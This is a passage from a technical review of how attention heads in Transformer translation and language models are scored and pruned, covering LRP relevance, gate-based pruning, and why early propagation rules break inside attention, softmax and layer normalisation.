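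This gap affects some heads more than others. The calculation stops at a head's output, before relevance reaches the head's weights and values, so the way relevance is divided between them cannot change that head's own score, but it can change the scores of everything below it. All the relevance in the encoder has passed through decoder-encoder attention, and relevance that reaches the first encoder layer may also have passed through attention in the five layers above. The scores for the lowest layer, which contains the most striking head in the study, therefore depend most on the unstated choice.

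### A few heads in each layer

In every layer, a few heads had much higher LRP relevance than the others. Voita and colleagues show this in plots for three of the models, with the heads of each layer sorted by relevance. They do not report how concentrated the relevance is, for example by giving the share of the top two heads. Each layer has eight heads, so the average share is 12.5%, with a few heads well above this level and most below it.

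They compared these scores with what they call a head's confidence, the average of its largest attention weight:

$$\mathrm{conf}_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j A_{ij}^h$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is an attention weight, as before, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the evaluation sentences. A confident head usually puts most of its attention on one token. The maximum leaves out the marker at the end of the sentence, on the grounds that it is not a real token. A head that gives 0.85 to the end marker and never more than 0.1 to any word therefore has low confidence, even though its attention is sharp.

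Leaving out the marker makes sense if it absorbs surplus attention, as the separator token seems to do in BERT. But in the English-French translation model of *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, the marker contributed more to the output than any other source position. Unlike confidence, LRP includes what a head carries from the marker.

Voita and colleagues judged by eye, from the subtitle model, that relevance and confidence agree with one exception in the first layer. They reported no correlation coefficient. The agreement lends some support to the relevance scores, because an independent quantity picks out similar heads. It also means that for most heads in this model, a computationally intensive backward pass added little to a statistic easily computed from the attention weights.

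*Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021), which uses confidence as one of its measures of importance, credits the 2019 paper by Voita and colleagues with showing that a small set of confident heads is responsible for most of the model's performance. The 2019 relevance analysis does not show this, because it divides up the logit of the model's preferred word and does not measure translation quality. Any claim about performance has to rest on the second half of the paper, where Voita and colleagues prune heads.

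### What the high-ranking heads do

Voita and colleagues examined attention patterns to find out what the heads were doing, focusing on heads that LRP had ranked highly. They identified three functions: pointing to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation, and pointing to rare words. They then defined tests that could be applied to any head. All the tests use attention weights, so they measure where a head gathers information but not what it does with it.

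A head counts as positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. This position was always the token just before or just after the one being updated. The positional heads were largely the same heads that ranked as most relevant and most confident. The maximum attention weight of each positional head averaged above 0.8 for all three target languages.

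A test for syntactic heads is harder to design because grammar and position overlap. English adjectives usually stand right before their nouns, so a head that always points to the next word would attend to the noun most of the time without tracking grammar. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always chooses the most frequent relative position for the relation. They ran an automatic parser, CoreNLP, over a large set of held-out sentences and counted how often a head's largest attention weight linked the same two words as the parser did. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the baseline's.

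The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation in the two English-Russian models, in percent.

| Relation | WMT, best head | WMT, baseline | Subtitles, best head | Subtitles, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb to direct object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Direct object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
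| Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The evidence is strong for direct objects. A head that links a verb to its object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the best fixed position, must be using more than distance. The evidence is good for subjects, particularly in the subtitle model, and thin for adjectives and adverbs. Some of these cases pass or fail depending on how the 10% criterion is read. An accuracy of 42% against a baseline of 33% passes if "10% higher" is relative to the baseline, but fails if it means ten percentage points.

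The best verb-to-subject head beats its baseline by 10 points on WMT and by 32 on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that the difference is related to grammatical person. Around 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, where "I" and "you" are common. Russian verbs change their endings with the person of the subject, so a model that translates dialogue benefits more from identifying the subject. That is plausible, but sentence length could also explain the difference. The baselines differ between the two datasets, which implies that the test sentences did too, and an eight-token subtitle has few wrong words for a head to attend to. Voita and colleagues leave the question open and draw no strong conclusions from the comparison between Russian, German and French.

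In all four models, one head in the first layer had much higher relevance than the other seven. This head was the exception to the match between relevance and confidence, and it pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the subtitle model, excluding sentences containing only the 500 most common tokens, it gave its largest weight to the rarest token 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. Picking at random from an eight-token sentence would find the rarest token about 13% of the time. In the WMT models, the head pointed to one of the two rarest tokens more than half the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice from 24 tokens.

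This is the paper's best argument for computing relevance at all. In four separately trained models, LRP singled out a head that there was no obvious reason to examine, and the head then proved to have a clear function. A score that was mostly noise would be unlikely to pick out such a head each time.

The consistency across all four models does not quite establish that the rare-word head matters as much as its score suggests. Under the basic rule, a head that adds large numbers to the token vectors can receive a lot of relevance. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that rare words have longer vectors than common ones inside BERT's heads. If that was also true of these translation models, a head that attends to rare words would add large vectors to the sum and receive large shares of relevance. Those shares might be deserved, since rare words tend to carry the content of a sentence, but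 the consistency could also come from a property of rare-word vectors shared by all four models.

The more general claim that important heads have interpretable functions has a similar problem. Voita and colleagues chose the three functions after looking mainly at heads with high relevance, so it is not very surprising that these heads fit them best. Someone who studied the low-ranking heads for as long might have found functions there too. This objection applies less to the overlap for positional heads, because their definition is simple enough that someone could have written it in advance.

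### Why the scores cannot be compared across layers

Suppose three heads in one layer have raw relevance of 3.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and three heads in another layer have 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Normalising by the layer totals, 4.0 and 0.4, gives scores of 75%, 20% and 5% in both layers. The first layer's weakest head had ten times the raw relevance of the second layer's weakest head, and more than half that of the second layer's strongest, but these differences can't be recovered from the normalised scores.

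Conservation does not prevent this, because relevance can also pass through the residual connection, as half of it did in the two-head example above. When a layer's heads hardly change the token vectors, most of the layer's relevance takes that route, and normalising over the heads treats the small remainder as the total.

The plots therefore support the claim that each layer's relevance is concentrated in a few of its own heads. They cannot support a ranking of all 48 heads or the claim that a few heads carry most of the encoder's contribution. With the same plots, two or three heads might account for most of the relevance that went to heads if one layer received nearly all of it, but a dozen or more would be needed if all six layers received equal amounts. *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (2021) correctly describes the scores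 as the relative importance of heads within each block.

Michel and colleagues also normalised their gradient scores by layer, dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the layer's squared scores, and sorted the heads of the whole model into one list. Their method turns both sets of scores above into roughly 0.96, 0.26 and 0.06. In a layer where eight heads are equally important, each gets 0.35, while a layer with a single dominant head gives that head almost 1. Dominant heads from uneven layers therefore rank near the top of the list, whatever their layer contributes in total. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting heads only within each layer.

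Publishing the raw totals alongside the shares, or dividing by the logit instead of by the layer's heads, would have been a simple way to keep the scores comparable between layers. Either change would also have exposed the scores to the next problem, which normalisation makes harder to see.

### Cancellation

Two heads write +10 and −9 into the same entry of a token's vector. The entry is 1, and the layers above have given it relevance 1. The basic rule assigns the first head

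$$\frac{10}{10-9}\times 1=10$$

and the second head −9. The two scores add up to 1, so conservation holds perfectly. A third head writes +1 into another entry, which also has relevance 1 and no other source, and gets a score of 1.

According to these scores, the first head is ten times as important as the third. In one sense that is right. If the entry feeds straight into the logit, removing the first head alone lowers the logit by 10, and removing the third lowers it by 1. But removing the first two heads together also lowers the logit by only 1. If those two heads always work against each other, their joint influence is small, even though their separate scores are large. A head could have relevance 1 in each of nine separate entries, with no cancellation, and still rank below the first head, whose score comes from a single entry.

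*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gives the general form of this example. If a sum with relevance 1 has the terms $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, the basic rule gives each term a relevance equal to its value. With $a=5$, the scores are about 148 and −147. Increasing $a$ moves them arbitrarily far apart, while their total stays at 1. Chefer and colleagues were writing about residual connections, where the terms are a token's existing vector and the update to it. The rule divides relevance among the heads of a layer in the same way, because their outputs are also summed.

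Cancellation distorts the scores more when the relevance coming from above is slightly wrong. If the two heads write +10 and −9.9, the entry is 0.1, and an error of 0.1 in its relevance becomes an error of 10 in one head's score and −9.9 in the other's. Errors of this size are plausible in a Transformer, because relevance passes through many products and normalisation steps before it reaches an encoder head. Bach and colleagues had introduced the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to keep denominators away from zero, but the formulas in the 2019 appendix include no such constant.

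The final normalisation can make matters worse. Suppose that a layer has two heads, and that each has half of the relevance at nine out of ten generation steps. At the tenth step, their raw scores are 1.0 and −0.9. Dividing by the sum, 0.1, gives shares of 1,000% and −900%. Averaged over the ten steps, the first head scores 145% and the second −45%, even though they tied at nine of them. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would give averages of about 50% and 40%, so the detail missing from the paper's description can change the scores substantially.

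This does not prove that cancellation distorted the published rankings. Voita and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole development set, and random distortions would not easily put the positional heads and the rare-word head at the top. But the paper reports nothing that would rule out distortion, such as the raw scores, the number of negative scores, or a comparison with a second propagation rule.

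Chefer and colleagues make a related complaint, that nobody had evaluated the relevance scores directly. They also object that the calculation stops at the heads and never reaches the input. This is a fair objection if the goal is to explain a translation in terms of its words, but it does not affect the head scores, which are complete once relevance reaches the heads. They also misread the 2019 paper as using the scores to prune the less relevant heads. In the pruning experiments, further training determines which heads to close, without using relevance. The pruning results in the second half of the paper can therefore contradict the relevance scores in the first, which makes them a useful check on those scores.

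## Removing heads to test whether a few suffice, from 2019

The claim that a few heads matter most can mean three things. A few heads may receive most of the relevance, which describes how LRP divides up a logit. A model may need only a few heads after further training has adapted it to losing the others. Or it may need only a few heads without further training or any other change.

A head's share of the relevance doesn't show whether that head alone is enough for the right answer. Suppose that four heads each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the closest rival has a logit of 0.5. Each head receives a quarter of the relevance, but any one of them would be enough. Now suppose that one head adds 9, ten others add 0.1 each, and the rival has a logit of 9.5. The first head receives 90% of the relevance, but removing the other ten changes the answer.

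In the second half of their 2019 paper, Voita and colleagues tested how few heads a translation model needs after further training. The same year, Michel and colleagues tested how many heads a model needs without further training.

### A gate on each head

Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. These gates do not depend on the input, unlike those in an LSTM, so a removed head is removed for every sentence.

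Ideally, training would penalise the model for the number of gates that are not 0, a count known as the $L_0$ norm. But training works by following slopes, and this count has no useful slope because it stays the same while a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.001, then drops by one when the gate reaches 0.

Voita and colleagues got around this with a technique that other researchers had developed for pruning individual weights. They made each gate random, drawing a new value for every batch of training data from a "Hard Concrete" distribution. The draw begins with a number $s$ between 0 and 1, whose distribution depends on a learned parameter $\phi_h$. The next step stretches the range slightly at both ends and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

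$$g_h=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ (1+2\varepsilon)s-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

With ε = 0.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. The gate therefore has a real chance of being exactly 0, and this chance changes smoothly with $\phi_h$. Adding up each gate's chance of not being 0 gives a penalty that training can reduce step by step:

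$$L=L_{\text{xent}}+\lambda\sum_h\bigl(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss. Three heads whose chances of being open are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 add 1.5λ to the total. In effect, a head stays open only if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than λ. Because λ is the same in every layer, the method can compare heads across the whole encoder, unlike the layer-normalised relevance scores.

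Almost every gate ended up nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be closed. For testing, Voita and colleagues fixed each gate at its more likely value, 0 or 1, which left an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads.

They trained the full model until it converged, then added the gates and continued training with the penalty. When they pruned encoder heads, they froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the removed heads. The rest of the encoder, including the remaining heads and the feed-forward blocks, could still change.

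### Translation quality with a fraction of the heads

Both 2019 studies measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a model's translations with human ones. It counts how many of the model's words also appear in the human translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of matching sequences of length $n$, then

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\times B\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

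The factor $B$ is 1 unless the model's translations are too short, which makes it smaller. For example, if the model writes "the cat sat on a mat" and the human translator wrote "the cat sat on the mat", the four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and BLEU is about 54. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

The English-Russian WMT model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its full score with 10 of its 48 encoder heads. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with only 4 of 48. At least two of its six encoder layers therefore had no attention heads left, and in those layers token vectors reached the feed-forward block only through the residual connection. Both losses are small compared with the gap of almost 1 BLEU between the original Transformer, with eight heads per layer, and a lower-scoring version of the same size with one.

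A model can lose some of its abilities even when its BLEU score drops only slightly. BLEU gives no extra weight to important words, so dropping "not" from a long sentence lowers the score little more than dropping "the". Removing a head that mattered only for a rare construction could barely change the overall score.

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder, and compared each pruned model with a new model with the same number of heads in each layer, trained from random weights. With 75 heads left, the pruned WMT model scored 29.62 and the new one 29.47, against 29.6 for the full model. With 26 heads left, the scores were 28.90 and 28.41. On subtitles, a pruned model with 28 heads scored 32.27, the new one 31.84 and the full model 32.4.

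Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. The results fit this, although the pruned models also benefited from two rounds of training. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) supports the same conclusion for a larger Transformer. Removing up to three-quarters of the heads early in training lowered BLEU by an average of 0.1 for Turkish-English, whereas removing heads before training gave lower quality. The extra heads seem to help the model learn, even if it can later work without them.

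A model that never had more than 26 heads scored within 1.2 BLEU of one with 144, which is a fairly small gap. Many of the heads in the full model therefore contribute little to average translation quality, however one chooses them.

### Which roles survive

To see what the remaining heads did, Voita and colleagues took models trained on subtitles, at different stages of encoder pruning, and applied their attention-based role tests. The model with 17 heads still had heads in all the roles they had identified, which were positional, syntactic and rare-word. With fewer heads, positional heads also started to follow grammatical relations, so a single head could pass several role tests.

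The result is harder to interpret when a remaining head takes over the role of a removed one. If a positional head learns to link verbs to their objects after the original verb-object head is removed, the role mattered enough for the model to recover it, but the original head was replaceable. The surviving head has also changed since LRP scored it.

Labelling heads by their attention patterns can also mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer Transformer that copied sequences of brackets with over 96% accuracy. Some of its layers had simple patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets, but none of these patterns explained how the model copied its input, which it could do through its residual connections. A head in a pruned translation model may likewise have a recognisable pattern that has little to do with why the head survived.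 This is less likely when training penalises open heads, because each head the model keeps adds to the penalty.

### Removing heads without retraining

Michel and colleagues removed heads from two models and changed nothing else. One was an English-French translation model with 16 heads per layer, and the other was a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

In the first experiment, removing a single head from the translation model's encoder had a statistically significant effect on BLEU for only eight of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score went up. Most heads were therefore unnecessary as long as all the others stayed in place.

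Michel and colleagues next reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In BERT, this caused no significant loss in any layer. Most layers of the translation model also did well with one head, but keeping only one decoder-encoder head in the last layer lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU from 36.05. In a more cautious test, they chose the best head on one test set and measured the loss on another. The drop was then 18.89 BLEU, and half of the translation model's layers showed no significant loss.

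Michel and colleagues also tested how many heads the whole model can lose at once, which neither earlier experiment shows. They ranked all the heads by gradient sensitivity and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably declined. On some other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60%. Beyond these points, performance fell sharply.

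They also tried ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This worked less well than the gradient ranking, possibly because removing one head at a time understates the importance of heads that duplicate each other's work.

Decoder-encoder attention was again the most sensitive to removal. Removing more than 60% of these heads ruined the translations, while removing 80% of the heads in either kind of self-attention still left a BLEU score of around 30. Voita and colleagues found a similar order with their gates, which closed encoder heads first and kept decoder-encoder heads longest. One would expect decoder-encoder attention to matter most, because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence.

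Some heads come to matter more than others during training. In a smaller German-English model, Michel and colleagues found that after one or two passes through the training data, BLEU fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score.

### Retraining or a better choice of heads?

Voita and colleagues could remove far more heads than Michel and colleagues, but the two studies differed in how they chose heads and in whether they trained the model further. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) ran both methods on the same German-English model, which had 72 heads. They also tested their own method, which learns an importance weight for every head, both with the rest of the model frozen and with it still training.

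With 24 heads left and no retraining, choosing heads by the gradient ranking gave a BLEU score of about 0, while using learned weights in the same model gave more than 20. Michel and colleagues had therefore underestimated how many heads a model can lose without retraining, because their ranking did not find the best ones to keep. Li and colleagues did better still by training the model and the weights together, which lost only 4.22 BLEU with 4 of the 72 heads left.

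The gates of Voita and colleagues did about as well as this joint method until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, but it was hard to control how many heads they kept. In BERT, raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11, and a larger λ sometimes kept more heads than a smaller one. The exact number left in any one experiment therefore depends partly on luck in tuning.

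Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed randomly chosen heads from an English-Russian Transformer of the same design as the one used by Voita and colleagues, then trained the model for 30 more epochs (passes through the data). They averaged the results over three random selections. The full models in the two studies had slightly different BLEU scores, 29.6 and 29.09, so the table gives the change in BLEU from each study's full model.

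| Share of all heads removed | Learned gates | New model with the same layout | Random heads, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (random: 50%) | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| 82% (random: 81%) | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.12 |

With 60% of the heads removed, random selection did at least as well as learned gates. The gates did better only when at least three-quarters of the heads were removed, by 0.3 to 0.4 BLEU. Scores for different random selections varied by roughly 0.2 BLEU, so the gates' advantage is probably real but not large, and it comes from comparing two separate studies.

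Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep heads in the locations that Voita and colleagues had found important, such as the lower layers of self-attention and the upper layers of decoder-encoder attention. With 60% of heads removed, keeping heads in those locations lowered BLEU by 0.10, while removing mainly from them lowered it by 0.31. With 40% removed, however, removing mainly from those locations gave the better score, by 0.40 BLEU. After retraining, it was unclear even whether decoder-encoder attention was especially important. Leaving it with the fewest heads was the best of three options with 60% of heads removed and the worst with 82% removed.

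These results are stronger evidence than the original experiment that a translation model needs few heads after retraining, because even a random selection of heads works. But if retraining can repair almost any loss of 60% of the heads, then surviving that much pruning is only weak evidence that a head was important in the original model.

### How far pruning confirms the relevance scores

Voita and colleagues regard their pruning results as confirmation of the relevance analysis. They report that positional and syntactic heads, which LRP had tended to rank highly, were the last to be pruned. This agreement gives their view some support, because the gates work independently of the propagation rules. If the relevance scores had been mostly noise, there would be no particular reason for the two methods to agree.

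But the agreement is between kinds of heads, not individual heads. Voita and colleagues do not report how many of the heads with the highest relevance survived pruning, and they assigned roles to the survivors in the pruned model, after some roles had moved to other heads. The rare-word head is harder to fit with this agreement. LRP had ranked it far above the rest of the first layer, but Voita and colleagues name only positional and syntactic heads as the last to be pruned.

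The two methods also measure different things, so a head could have high relevance and still be easy to replace. Disagreement between the methods would not have refuted the relevance scores, and their agreement therefore gives the scores only limited support. The comparison with random heads weakens that support further. Budhraja and colleagues tested the locations of heads, not their relevance scores, so their result shows that successful pruning is a weak test of LRP's ranking, but not that the ranking is wrong. Later researchers tested the ranking more directly by removing heads in order of relevance.

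### Large language models as they stand

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so most recent studies remove heads without retraining. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed a quarter of the heads from LLaMA3.1-8B using each of four existing methods. The share of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell from 49.66% to between 0.76% and 2.58%. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it fell much less, from 70.59% to between 45% and 57%.

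Liu and Liu's own method did better, with 36.16% on GSM8K, but it is a milder intervention because it removes only the queries and keys in the top eight layers. Each token there keeps its value path but stops gathering information from other tokens. As with the gradient ranking of 2019, the four older methods may also have done poorly because they chose the wrong heads.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, searched more thoroughly. They froze the weights of four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and fitted a gate to every head. They did this twice, once with a small pressure towards opening the gates and once towards closing them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant to the task.

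By this test, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 64.6% to common-sense questions, but only 39.0% to mathematics, where more than half of the heads helped. Nam and colleagues scored the models on the probability they gave to a correct solution written in advance. GSM8K is a harder test for a model with heads removed, because the model has to write the whole solution itself and one early mistake can make the rest wrong.

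Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times from different random starting points, and the helpful heads were mostly different each time. On syntax, between 0.7% and 1.5% of a model's heads helped in all ten runs, while around 70% helped in at least one, so many different small sets of heads were enough. On mathematics, the sets overlapped more, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run. LRP gives each head one score in the intact model, so a ranking by relevance cannot show that a different set of heads would have worked just as well.

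Single heads can matter a great deal for narrower tasks. *SEAL* (2025) describes removing one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a model for long documents, and asking the model to find a number hidden in a text. Removing certain heads changed accuracy by about 20% or more, sometimes improving it. Michel and colleagues found no comparable effect when they removed single encoder heads from their translation model, but they measured BLEU, which averages over everything a translation requires, whereas this task depends on finding one item.

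How many heads a model needs therefore depends heavily on the test. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 heads in GPT-2-XL, about 61% of the total, without retraining. These heads were chosen because they seemed redundant on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and removing them improved the model's perplexity there (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) by 0.92. But the model also reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised passages word for word, so the removed heads had contributed heavily to recalling those passages.

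## Why the early rules fail inside attention, and the first repairs, 2020 to 2022

The early rules of Bach and colleagues cover functions of a sum. Between a logit and an encoder head, relevance passes through three operations that do not fit these rules: the product of attention weights and values, the softmax that produces the weights, and layer normalisation. Depending on the operation, the rules can double the relevance, make it extremely large, or lose nearly all of it.

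### Attention weights times values

Suppose that an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4. The output is 2, and the layers above have given it a relevance of 2. To find the value's share, the basic rule treats the attention weight as a fixed coefficient. To find the weight's share, it treats the value as the fixed coefficient:

$$R_v=\frac{0.5\times 4}{2}\times 2=2 \qquad\qquad R_a=\frac{4\times 0.5}{2}\times 2=2$$

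Each calculation is fine on its own, but together they turn a relevance of 2 into 4.

The problem remains when a real head adds up many such products. Chefer and colleagues showed that the basic rule assigns the output's full relevance to the attention-weight matrix and then assigns it again to the value matrix. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to the ε-rule and the z+-rule.

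The error compounds from layer to layer. Relevance doubles when it passes through the heads, but not when it takes the residual connection. If half of the relevance goes each way, and the relevance given to the attention weights reaches the layer below without loss, the total grows by half in every layer. After six layers it is about 11 times the logit, so the relevance scores are no longer shares of the logit.

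It is less clear who made this mistake. Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to Ding and colleagues' recurrent translation model, but that model's definitions suggest that its attention weights received no relevance, in which case the relevance would not have doubled.

### Softmax

LRP must pass any relevance given to an attention weight back through the softmax to the matching scores, which are the scaled products of queries and keys. Softmax gives a positive weight even to a score of 0. If all $N$ tokens have a matching score of 0, for example, each gets an attention weight of $1/N$. That weight can have a lot of relevance, and the identity rule, which LRP uses for ordinary activation functions, passes all of it to the score of 0.

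The next step divides by the attention score. Suppose an attention weight has a relevance of 0.5, and its score came from the query (3, 1) and the key (1, −3), whose dot product is 3 − 3 = 0. The basic rule divides by zero. The ε-rule with ε = 0.000001 assigns the two products relevances of 1.5 million and −1.5 million, which sum to 0 instead of the original 0.5.

Adding the same number to every matching score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a head with scores of 0 and 1 behaves exactly like a head with scores of 10 and 11. Yet the relevance calculation breaks down for the first head and not for the second.

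Achtibat and colleagues show the effect in the language model LLaMA 2-7B. They gave it a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition climbed, and computed each token's relevance to a digit of the answer. With the identity rule for softmax, the scores reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ and looked like random noise. With two treatments of softmax that are more stable, they stayed between −4 and 4. This is only one prompt, but the error is so large that testing more is hardly necessary.

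### Layer normalisation

Leaving aside its learned scale and offset, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the spread:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Layer normalization turns both (3, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) into roughly (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), because doubling the first entry also doubles the spread. A small change to the 3 therefore barely changes the output, so the derivative is practically zero. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by its derivative, gives the 3 almost no relevance, even though the whole output would be zero without it.

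Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general result for Gradient×Input:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance gets through, and the rest ends up in a bias term. Gradient×Input replaces the function with its tangent at the current input, which is a slope times the input plus a constant. When the slope is zero, the constant equals the entire output and is not attributed to any input.

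The formula describes only the total, so individual entries can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones then cancel almost completely. In the original Transformer and in BERT, layer normalisation comes after each addition, so even relevance propagated through the residual connection passes through the normalisation.

### Sharing out the constant

Three of the researchers behind the 2019 head scores, Voita, Sennrich and Titov, proposed a repair in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They kept the linear approximation for softmax and layer normalisation but divided its constant equally among the $n$ inputs. With the zero vector as the reference point, input $i$ contributes the following part to output $f_j$:

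$$z_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}f_j(0)+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i$$

A head with matching scores of 0 and 1 has attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If both scores were 0, each weight would be 0.5, and splitting the first weight's 0.5 equally gives each score a starting share of 0.25. The first weight's slopes with respect to the two scores are 0.197 and −0.197. Multiplying each score by its slope and adding the starting share gives 0.25 and 0.05, so the score of 0 gets 82% of the first weight's relevance.

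The same situation caused the explosion above, and Achtibat and colleagues report values of about $10^{15}$ for this treatment too. However, they changed only the softmax rule and kept their own rules everywhere else, which divide by sums of positive and negative terms. Voita, Sennrich and Titov used the z+-rule for weighted sums, which would give all the relevance of the score 3 − 3 to the 3, so the values would not explode. Achtibat and colleagues also left the 2021 method out of their main comparison because it was unstable in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for those experiments.

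The formula looks weaker for layer normalisation, where $f_j(0)$ is zero apart from the learned offset, so the constant adds nothing. For the vector (3, 0, 0), the slope terms are also practically zero, which leaves almost nothing to base the shares on.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov measured how much each translated word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words the model has already generated. They trained English-French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the relevance over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated source relevance on fewer tokens. During training, the source's share of relevance first fell, then rose, then slowly fell again.

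They also replaced the beginning of the translation with part of an unrelated sentence. A single wrong token made the source's share drop sharply. They link this drop to hallucination, where a model writes fluent text that has little to do with the source.

The best evidence for the scores comes from models trained with some words replaced at random. Replacing 10% of the translation's words in training should make a model rely less on them and more on the source, and the source's share did rise. Replacing source words instead lowered the source's share, as expected, when the models were given translation beginnings unrelated to the source. The scores therefore changed in the right direction, but this does not show that their sizes were correct.

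The method of Voita, Sennrich and Titov still has two weaknesses. They counted only positive contributions because heatmaps that included negative ones seemed unreasonable to them, so plausible patterns are weak evidence for the method. They also applied the z+-rule to the product of attention weights and values, which doubles the relevance, and then treated the total for each prediction as 1. Fixing the total does not restore the balance between source and translation. Relevance that reaches the source passes through encoder attention layers that relevance on the translation side does not, so doubling would inflate the source's share. This is an inference from the published formulas, and it would not hold if the code rescales the relevance at each step.

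### Rescaling and adding gradients

Chefer and colleagues dealt with the doubling directly. After applying the basic rule to both parts of a product or a residual connection, they rescale the results. If the two parts have received totals of $S_u$ and $S_v$, and the output's relevance is $R$, the new totals are

$$\bar S_u=\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R \qquad\qquad \bar S_v=\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R$$

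In the example of 0.5 times 4, each factor had received 2 and now gets 1. The basic rule always gives the two matrices equal totals, so attention weights and values each end up with half the relevance. A rule from 2024 produces the same split but is derived differently.

Rescaling also keeps relevance scores small at residual connections. If the basic rule has given a token's existing vector a relevance of 10 and the update −9, rescaling turns these into 0.53 and 0.47. The scores still add up to 1, but the update gets almost half the relevance even though it worked against the result. Losing the negative sign is a serious drawback for head scores, where the sign separates heads that support an answer from heads that oppose it.

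Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, keep only the positive products, average them over the heads of a layer, and combine the layers into one map of the input. The average hides how much each head contributed. A layer where one of 12 heads has a product of 1.2 and the others have 0 gives the same 0.1 as a layer where all 12 have 0.1. An analyst could read each head's scores before the averaging, but Chefer and colleagues evaluated only the finished maps. The values in these maps are also no longer shares of the output. Achtibat and colleagues point out that multiplying relevance by a gradient gives something closer to an average of squared relevance.

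They work well as maps. Chefer and colleagues tested them on ViT-base, an image-classification Transformer, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should barely affect it.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
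|---|---|---|
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| LRP down to the last attention layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention weights combined across layers | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |

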